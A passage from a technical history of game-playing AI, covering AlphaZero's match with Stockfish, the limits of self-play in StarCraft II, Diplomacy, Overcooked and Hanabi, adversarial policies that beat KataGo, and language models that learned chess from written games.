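DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide that time freely among its moves. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship.

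| Match | Games | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost | AlphaZero's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 preprint | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% |
| *Science*, 2018 | 1,000 | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57% |

By the Elo formula, a score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, and 57 per cent to about 50. The critics were therefore probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but probably wrong that Stockfish would have won a fair match. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. It still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

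AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different hardware, and no adjustment can make the comparison entirely fair. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero could not make good use of ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, but each AlphaZero evaluation took far more arithmetic. DeepMind also ran all the matches itself.

### Forty-four million games and a human career

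Pumperla and Ferguson guessed that a Go player gets through five or ten thousand games before turning professional. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, at least 4,400 times as many. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish 182,500, less than half a per cent of AlphaZero's total. AlphaZero also played almost four times as many games as there are in MegaBase.

People learn far more from each game than AlphaZero did. But the comparison doesn't measure how much practice a human would need without books, because people do not start from the rules alone. They read, have teachers, talk over their games with opponents and come to the game with years of experience of planning and of other people. AlphaZero's total is the number of games it played to learn without this help.

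The two learners also stopped at different levels. After about three sevenths of its training, or roughly 19 million games, AlphaZero was already ahead of Stockfish, which was far stronger than any human. AlphaZero must have passed the best human players after fewer games.

Games are also a poor unit for comparing AlphaZero with people. AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds over each training move, so an 80-move game would last about three seconds. Measured in time, it needed about four times as much experience as a person, rather than thousands of times as much. Its 5,000 chips ran for nine hours, a total of 45,000 chip-hours, while the masters in Gobet and Campitelli's survey had spent an average of 11,053 hours on chess by the time they reached that level. AlphaZero was still far less efficient than a person, since each chip examined about 20,000 positions a second. At 800 simulations per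 move, its training games involved nearly three trillion simulations.

DeepMind also had little reason to limit the number of games, because its computers could play more than a thousand a second. The result shows that 44 million games were enough with this method, but not how few would have been enough.

### Search, self-play and computing power

AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, the 40-day version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. The lower rating was slightly below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144) and almost 700 points below that of the program that had beaten Lee Sedol (3,739). Comparisons between ratings this far apart are only rough, but AlphaGo Zero clearly relied on search to play better than the best people.

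Search needs good guidance, however. In 2016, a version of AlphaGo that searched with rollouts alone had a rating of 1,457, below the 1,517 of the copying policy without search. The comparison with the copying network showed that self-play gave AlphaGo Zero better guidance than human games did. But its self-play included search at every move, and Silver and colleagues did not report a version trained without it. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice itself and how much from search correcting that practice.

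Two older chess programs, both using traditional search, offer some evidence that strong play required neither AlphaZero's kind of search nor self-play. Silver and colleagues describe Meep, which learned by self-play from random weights, using human-designed features, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. DeepChess learned to judge positions from the games of human experts and played like a strong grandmaster.

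Extra computing power during a match helped less than better training did. AlphaGo gained 250 rating points when DeepMind moved it from a machine with 8 graphics processors to a network with 176. But AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. Computing power mattered most in training, because it determined how many games the program could play.

Independent projects have since repeated the results with far fewer resources. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project begun in 2018, generated its self-play games on volunteers' computers. In 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which neither DeepMind nor Leela's developers ran. In Go, David Wu's program KataGo surpassed a strong earlier replication after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Some of the reduction came from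 general improvements and some from knowledge of Go, such as training the network to predict who would own each point on the board. Another team used two PCs with entry-level graphics cards to train a program that beat a professional on a small 9-by-9 board. People later learned to exploit gaps in such programs' play.

In 2020, after Stockfish's match with AlphaZero, its developers added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, an idea that came from shogi programs. By 2023 they had removed all the handwritten scoring rules but kept the traditional search. They first trained the network on scores from Stockfish's own searches, and later mostly on data from Leela Chess Zero, whose games come from self-play.

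## Where self-play was not enough: StarCraft, Diplomacy, cooperative games and weaknesses in Go, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing only against itself. Self-play suits these games because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Researchers who tried self-play in games with allies, partners or far more possible actions usually had to train on human games as well. Others showed that even in Go, a very strong self-taught program can lose to an opponent that most amateurs could beat.

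### Why self-play suits two-player games

Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by picking each option at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, for example, the random player wins, loses and draws equally often. When both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. If the game favors neither side, a player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against any opponent.

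Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that suitable self-play methods converge to such a strategy. With enough computing power and memory, self-play could therefore solve any finite game of this kind without human games.

The argument for self-play depends on the players having opposed interests, because an opponent's mistakes can only help the program, while a partner's can hurt it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In a competitive game, the program chooses a move that earns 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, where the two players share their score, the program chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies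 correctly. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

Even with two opposed players, simple self-play may never reach an equilibrium. In an example from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a rock-paper-scissors program that favours rock learns to play paper, because paper beats its current self, then scissors, and then rock again. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training the program against a mixture of all its earlier versions, and in two-player zero-sum games that mixture converges to an equilibrium.

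With more than two players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player. An equilibrium means only that no player gains by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. A game can have many equilibria, and a player who follows one may do very badly among people who follow another. Self-play did produce excellent six-player poker, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this may be because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

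### Two trained pairs that cannot play together

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a very small game to show what goes wrong. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each gets 1 point, or 0.9 for one particular lever. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Suppose two programs train together, and at first each pulls every lever about 10 per cent of the time. By chance, both start to pull lever 3 slightly more often, say 12 per cent. Pulling lever 3 then scores 0.12 points on average, and any other lever scores less than 0.10. Training makes both programs pull lever 3 more often, which raises its average score further, until they always pull it and score 1. A second pair, trained separately, might settle on lever 7 in the same way.

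| Players | Levers pulled | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the first pair | 3 and 3 | 1 |
| Both from the second pair | 7 and 7 | 1 |
| One from each pair | 3 and 7 | 0 |

More training would not help, because each pair already has a perfect score. If every pair is equally likely to settle on any of the nine full-value levers, players from different pairs will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers would do much better if they both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Pairs trained by self-play never settle on it, because they can earn a full point with another lever and don't need one that strangers would recognise.

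### StarCraft II

In the usual competitive form of the video game StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies on a map that each can see only in part. The game is zero-sum, so the equilibrium argument applies. But good strategies are hard to find, because a program has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it receives the result.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will steer it away from aircraft before it learns to use them well.

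DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players with very high ratings. They tested this imitation-only version anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, where its rating put it above 84 per cent of ranked players.

Human games continued to shape AlphaStar during the reinforcement learning that followed. It received a penalty whenever its policy moved away from that of the version trained to copy human players. In some games it also received a reward for building the same things in the same order as a particular human player.

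To keep AlphaStar from cycling through the same strategies, Vinyals and colleagues trained it in a league of opponents. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races (the factions a player can choose). These played against one another and against earlier members of the league, most often those they had trouble beating. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, exposing weaknesses that the main agents then had to fix. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that beat the whole league. DeepMind regularly saved copies of all these agents as new opponents, and over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

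Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to measure how much human games contributed, using one map, one race, less training and no exploiters. They rated the programs on an internal scale, where a program that never acts scores 0.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human games | 149 |
| Copying human games only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the copying version | 1,020 |
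| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

The version without human games was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Longer training might have improved it, but DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. Self-play that started from the copying version, without the penalty, scored only 84 points more than copying alone. Most of the improvement came from adding the penalty, which kept AlphaStar close to human play throughout training.

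Adding the main exploiters also raised the rating, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play among the latest agents reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as DeepMind's mixture of opponents. But its win rate against whichever earlier version was hardest to beat averaged only 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture, so the agents had forgotten how to beat some of their old opponents.

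After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's ratings on Battle.net were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. This was not superhuman, since DeepMind calculated a rating of 6,334 for Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised the project. Because the games were anonymous, opponents also had little chance to study AlphaStar and look for weaknesses.

### Diplomacy

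In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, and players rarely get far without support from others. Normally they negotiate before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their moves.

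If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 12 and 5 centres would have squares of 289, 144 and 25, and would score 63, 31 and 5 per cent. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tested it on a zero-sum, two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and its average score was 87 per cent. A statistical adjustment for luck lowered this to 78 per cent, which still put DORA well above the best humans.

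DORA also learned the seven-player game by self-play, but it did badly against programs that had learned from people. The table gives the score of one program playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that used search and human games. The "human start" program used the same kind of training as DORA but began with networks trained on human games, and the network that suggested moves stayed fixed during self-play.

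| One program | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did poorly among SearchBots, and SearchBot did even worse among DORAs. Two DORAs from separate training runs also played poorly together, so the problem was not simply a difference between people and machines. Two allies moving against a third player must agree on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works if both follow it, but the attack fails if they follow different ones, as in the lever game.

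The 2022 paper by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping self-play close to human habits. Their program, Diplodocus, works out how likely a player is to choose an action from two things: the probability τ that a network trained on human games gives the action, and the score Q that the action is likely to bring. In its simplest form, the rule is:

probability of an action ∝ τ × exp(Q / λ)

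The larger the number λ, the more human habits count. Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, but B would bring a score of 0.25 instead of 0.20. If λ is 0.1, the higher score multiplies B's odds by exp(0.05/0.1), or 1.65, and raises its probability to only 15 per cent. If λ is 0.01, the multiplier is 148 and B's probability rises to 94 per cent.

Diplodocus uses a range of values of λ to predict what the other players will do, because some people stick to common habits more than others. It chooses its own orders with a low λ, so it can look for the best action while still predicting that the others will play like people.

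Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third by Elo, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13 per cent. The differences at the top were too small to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

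A simpler program in the same tournament, which had learned the best response to a network that imitated people, ranked sixth with 23 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from predicting people and training against those predictions.

Cicero, which Meta presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in 2022, also had to negotiate. Its language model was trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. A planning program predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose Cicero's moves, and gave the language model the moves to propose in its messages. As with Diplodocus, self-play penalised departing too far from human behaviour.

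Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, almost twice an equal share among seven players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues also stress that its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent, but this follows from Cicero's own score, since the seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent.

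### Overcooked and Hanabi

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. In the version Carroll and colleagues built, they must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a model that imitated human players. They had only about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, and they set half of this data aside to build a second model for testing.

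The self-trained agents worked very well with copies of themselves, but with the second imitation of a human player they did much worse than agents that had practised with a human-like partner. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and when the partner filled the other, they stood waiting for soup that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in one direction and kept colliding with their partners until the partners gave way.

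Carroll and colleagues then paired the agents with 60 people. The agents that had practised with an imitation of a human player did better than the self-trained ones in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits.

The imitation may have helped only because it behaved unpredictably, which exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely because agents trained with a varied population of partners had the same problems as those trained with copies of themselves. But their population may not have been varied enough, and later researchers tried to make such populations more diverse.

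*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a weakness of training an agent with a pool of self-play partners. One such agent learned to make onion soup with many kinds of cook, because onion soup was the best choice in its kitchen. When a human partner preferred tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions and ruined the soup. The partners in the pool made onion soup in different ways, but none of them preferred another soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports better results from training with partners that had been trained to follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, though the margin was small.

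Conventions matter even more in Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order to complete five coloured stacks. They can give only a few hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards, so experienced players agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning. Self-trained agents invent their own codes. In one case that Carroll and colleagues cite, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would be unlikely to guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

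Hu and colleagues proposed a change to self-play called Other-Play. In every Hanabi training game, each partner sees the five colours shuffled differently, so a private code that depends on "red" stops working. In the lever game, the same idea would make a partner's choice among the nine equal levers unpredictable, so the agent would learn to pull the 0.9 lever. The table gives average Hanabi scores. "Card prediction" means the agent also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable.

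| Training | With its training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play hardly changed how well agents played with their training partners, but greatly improved their play with partners they had not trained with. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other training runs of the same design, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

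Off-belief learning, a later method, trains an agent to read each past action as if a fixed, simple player had made it, so hints can't carry the hidden meanings that a code needs. Other researchers returned to learning from human games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes agents trained with data from an online games site. When both played with unfamiliar partners, the agents scored higher than human experts who had more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience. The experts usually play with people they know, so the test did not favour them.

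Researchers still treat playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners as a hard problem. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) tries to solve it by training one agent with a population of partners. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 challenge that tests agents by pairing them with imitations of players from a public Hanabi site. It also cites a finding that people preferred partners with hand-written rules to partners trained by reinforcement learning, even when the two kinds scored similarly.

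### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go has no partners to coordinate with, so the equilibrium argument should apply in full. But it applies only to a program that has reached an equilibrium, and Go is far too large for anyone to check whether one has. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training opponents solely to beat it.

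Their method resembled AlphaGo Zero's training, except that the learner, called an adversary, played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary started from random weights and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have lost every game to the full program at first, so it played an earlier, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

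The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. These rules give a player no points for an area that still contains an enemy stone. Training this adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule against passing too early, which barely changed KataGo's strength in normal play. They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. This one won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to defend in time.

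| Simulations KataGo ran per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, with 4,096 simulations, was already much stronger than the best people. The adversary beat KataGo even though it was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs. Human experts learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help, and it worked against other strong Go programs too.

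Researchers found similar weaknesses in other self-play programs. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 90 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65 per cent when the copy ran 800 simulations per move. DORA had beaten top human players at two-player Diplomacy, but a program trained to exploit it beat it 90.5 per cent of the time.

Self-play leaves such gaps because, as Tesauro had warned, bad habits can go uncorrected in positions that a program's own games rarely reach. If the program rates a line of play as bad for either side, it will seldom enter it. AlphaGo Zero's random opening moves and added noise widen the range of positions, but they don't lead the program into a strange position that takes dozens of deliberate moves to build. An opponent trained to beat this particular program will search for those positions.

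More search reduced the problem but did not remove it, since search relies on the same network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Wang and colleagues found in a 2023 conference paper that versions of KataGo trained to resist the ring attack still had the underlying weakness. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to find such weaknesses during training, but they could also miss some.

### What human games supplied

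AlphaStar learned strategies from human StarCraft games that it would almost never have found by random exploration. A penalty for departing from human play kept those strategies in use while it learned to play them well. Better exploration or more computing power might eventually make the human games unnecessary, because the best way to play a zero-sum game doesn't depend on what people usually do.

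In Diplomacy and Hanabi, human data supplied conventions. Self-play alone cannot reveal which conventions people use, because several may work equally well. Other-Play can avoid arbitrary codes, but it cannot discover the ones human players share.

In Overcooked, human games supplied a model of the other player, including that player's mistakes. This took far less data than AlphaStar's imitation learning. About eight games in each kitchen were enough to improve an agent's play with strangers. Diplodocus and Cicero used human games both to learn the conventions and to predict what each player would do next.

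## Models that learned chess from written games, 2019 to 2026

AlphaStar and Cicero learned from human games and then played many of their own. Other programs learned only from writing about chess or from lists of moves, and played no games in training. Their results show how strong a player can become from text alone.

### A program that learned from comments

*SentiMATE* (Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy, 2019) describes a chess program built from the comments that players post about one another's moves. The researchers started with about 300,000 commented moves from an online forum and later added other websites. Many comments describe a plan or the position without judging the move, so the researchers labelled 2,700 comments by hand and trained a classifier to find those that did judge it. They then labelled 2,090 of these judgements as favourable or unfavourable and trained a second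 classifier on them, which classified 91 per cent of new comments correctly. Classifiers trained on ordinary text would have struggled, because phrases such as "an attack on the queen" sound negative outside chess.

SentiMATE was trained on about 15,000 chess moves, each marked good or bad. Its neural network learned to predict the mark from the board before and after each move. To play, SentiMATE looked one move ahead and chose the move with the best predicted mark.

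SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that played random legal moves. It had trouble delivering checkmate, so Kamlish and colleagues stopped the games after 40 moves and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish rated as ahead. This is a weak result, because nearly any human beginner would beat a random opponent. SentiMATE also beat a version of DeepChess, the program that had learned from expert games, but only when DeepChess looked a single move ahead. Neither program varied its play, so that test consisted of two games, one with each colour.

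SentiMATE is a poor test of how much a program could learn from explanations, because it reduced each comment to a single rating and discarded the reasons. Later work, such as *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024), extended the approach to chess textbooks. The stronger programs learned from game records instead.

### Predicting the next character

A language model reads a game as a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learns to predict the next character. After "1.e4 e5 2." that character is often N, for a knight move, and sometimes Q, for the early queen attack. Training on each game raises the probability the model gives to the character that followed. Nobody gives the model the rules or shows it a board. It can memorise common openings, but most games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. Knowing where the queen is helps the model predict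 a queen move on move 30, but it can work out the queen's position only from the earlier moves.

In *The Chess Transformer* (2020), Noever, Ciolino and Kalin trained language models on two collections of written games, one of 11,291 games and one of 2.19 million games between players rated above 2000. Another early model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, learned from 3.5 million games. According to the blog post *Debunking the Chessboard*, it played standard openings well but soon began to blunder.

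For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained two small models from random weights on 16 million Lichess games. The larger had 50 million weights. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it scored 64 per cent against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he rated at about 1300. By the Elo formula, the model's rating was about 1400. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth move, so the model was not repeating games it had memorised. In an earlier account, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen reported that one model reached 1500 after a few more days of training.

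A model that makes legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time still has about one chance in 13 of trying an illegal one over 40 moves, if the errors are spread evenly.

### Finding the board inside the model

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal and colleagues suggested chess as a test of whether language models keep track of a situation they only read about. If each move is written as a starting square and a destination, a researcher can stop the text after the starting square and see whether the model continues with a square that the piece there can reach.

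As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 512 of them in Karvonen's model. Karvonen trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to work out from these numbers what stood on each square. The probe has 13 options per square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. It can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them up, so it can't reconstruct the game by itself. If it succeeds, the model must already have worked out most of the position.

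The best probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares in games that neither it nor the model had seen. For a model with random weights, the best probe was correct on 75 per cent, probably because many squares are empty or still hold their usual piece.

This shows that the model contains a picture of the board, but not that it uses the picture to choose moves. To test whether it does, Karvonen edited the picture. When the model was about to move White's pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the numbers that represent a pawn on that square and left the text of the game unchanged. If the model uses the picture, it should then choose a move that would be legal on a board without that pawn. Its moves were legal on the edited board 92 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent without the edit. The editing was imperfect, since it also blurred the positions of other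 pawns.

The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 in 90.5 per cent of cases, against about 70 per cent when the model had random weights. Karvonen then compared the model's activations in games between strong players and games between weak ones, and added the difference to its activations as it played. This raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent in ordinary games, but from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. Random moves look like those of very weak players, so the model had apparently been predicting the bad moves that such players would make next.

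### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continues whatever text it receives. Users soon noticed that it could play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how Carlini gave the model a header like those in game databases, naming two famous grandmasters and their ratings, followed by the moves so far. The model continued the record with a move, and a small program passed that move to a chess server. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and none of its first few thousand moves was illegal.

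Two measurements put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at about the same strength. *Debunking the Chessboard* estimated its rating at around 1750 from games against chess programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reported 1755 from the model's games against other programs on Lichess. The first figure depends on estimated ratings for weakened versions of Stockfish and the second on the Lichess rating pool, so the close match is partly luck.

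Against Stockfish, the model produced an illegal move in 70 of 439 games, or 16 per cent. In 53 of those games it wrote all or the beginning of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, nearly always when it was playing Black. Stockfish checked 48 of these positions and found a forced checkmate for White in 19 and a large advantage for White in 25. The model may have been resigning, but the header in its prompt already gave the result as 1-0, which also made that continuation more likely. The other 17 games contained other illegal moves. If games lasted about 40 moves, that is roughly one illegal move in 1,000, which is consistent with Carlini seeing none.

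Carlini stressed that the model predicts moves and does not try to win. When he started a game with a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model brought out its own king, a terrible reply but the one people make when joking. The model also solved only half as many chess puzzles when he gave it a different, implausible sequence of moves leading to the same positions. He thought the strange moves might have led the model to predict the moves of weak players or to represent the board incorrectly. Karvonen's later experiment with random openings supports the first explanation, at least in part, since the small model recovered much of its strength when he made the players look stronger.

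### Why chat models played worse

Other OpenAI models available in 2023 did much worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The older text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, and GPT-4, a newer chat model, was also far less reliable. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that a year later the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play against Stockfish on a weak setting, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was again the only one that played well.

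One explanation was that training a model to hold conversations damages its chess. Another was that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had read more games. A lack of games can't fully explain GPT-4's weaker play, though. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) mentions that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher.

Dynomight later found that much of the difference came from the format of the request. GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of positions with valid replies and the model had to repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own (Willison, 2024). Repeating the moves turns a conversation back into something like a game record, the kind of text the model had learned chess from. GPT-4o therefore already had most of the ability but did not show it in the chat format.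 Training for conversation may still have weakened its play somewhat.

### Can a copier beat the players it copies?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can play better than the players whose games it learned from. A model that copied those players perfectly should play about as well as they do, mistakes included. The researchers trained models with 50 million weights, each on Lichess games by players at or below a certain rating, and then measured the models' strength on the Lichess scale by having them play Stockfish.

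| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than its players |

The first model was about 450 Elo points stronger than the best player it had learned from, which gives it an expected score of about 93 per cent against that player.

The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the model turns its probabilities into a move. At temperature 1 it plays each move with the probability it assigns to it, so it makes the same blunders as the players it learned from, equally often. Zhang and colleagues proved that, at this temperature, a perfect copy of several equally represented players can't outperform the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. Lower temperatures favour the most probable move, and near 0 the model always plays it, which works like a vote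 among all the players in its training data.

Two invented positions show when the vote helps. In the first, 40 per cent of players find the good move, and 10 per cent make each of six different mistakes. In the second, White has brought the queen out early and attacked Black's e-pawn. The good move is to defend the pawn with the knight, and 35 per cent of players do so. Another 55 per cent push the g-pawn and lose a rook, and 5 per cent choose each of two other bad moves. The table gives the chance that the model plays the good move. At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

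| Position | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players make different mistakes | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Most players make the same mistake | 35% | 28% | 0% |

In the first position, no single mistake gets more than 10 per cent of the votes, so the good move wins easily. In the second, the blunder gets the most votes, and the model plays worse than the average player it learned from. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player, but if players share an error, the model makes it every time. The second position is realistic, since beginners very often make this mistake.

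Voting can also combine different strengths. Suppose one player always finds the best move in the opening and moves at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse. If there are 30 legal moves, the best move has an average probability of about 52 per cent across the two players in either phase, and every other move has less than 2 per cent. A model that learned these averages and always picked the most probable move would play both phases perfectly. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection, and they call the removal of random errors skill denoising. A third possibility, skill generalization, is that a model goes beyond what any of its sources could do. They studied all three with simulated experts rather than chess players.

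In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

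Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing because those players choose more similar moves. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the games of weaker players. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player's errors are not random, because most others at that level miss the same things. The models may also have reached the limit of their size or training. All three ended up near 1500, and so did Karvonen's best model of the same size, although its training games came from players with an average rating of 1690. Zhang and colleagues did not train larger models to test which explanation was right. They also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

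### Grandmaster-level play from an engine's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million Lichess games, but not the moves people had played. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after it. Being a pawn ahead counts as a 59 per cent chance and being a rook ahead as about 86 per cent. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

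They then trained networks to predict these judgements. Given a position and a move, a network predicts which of 128 equal bands, from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of winning falls into. To play, it rates each legal move once, without calculating the opponent's replies, and picks the one with the highest rating.

| Program | Searches during play | Rating against programs on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
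|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million weights | No | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
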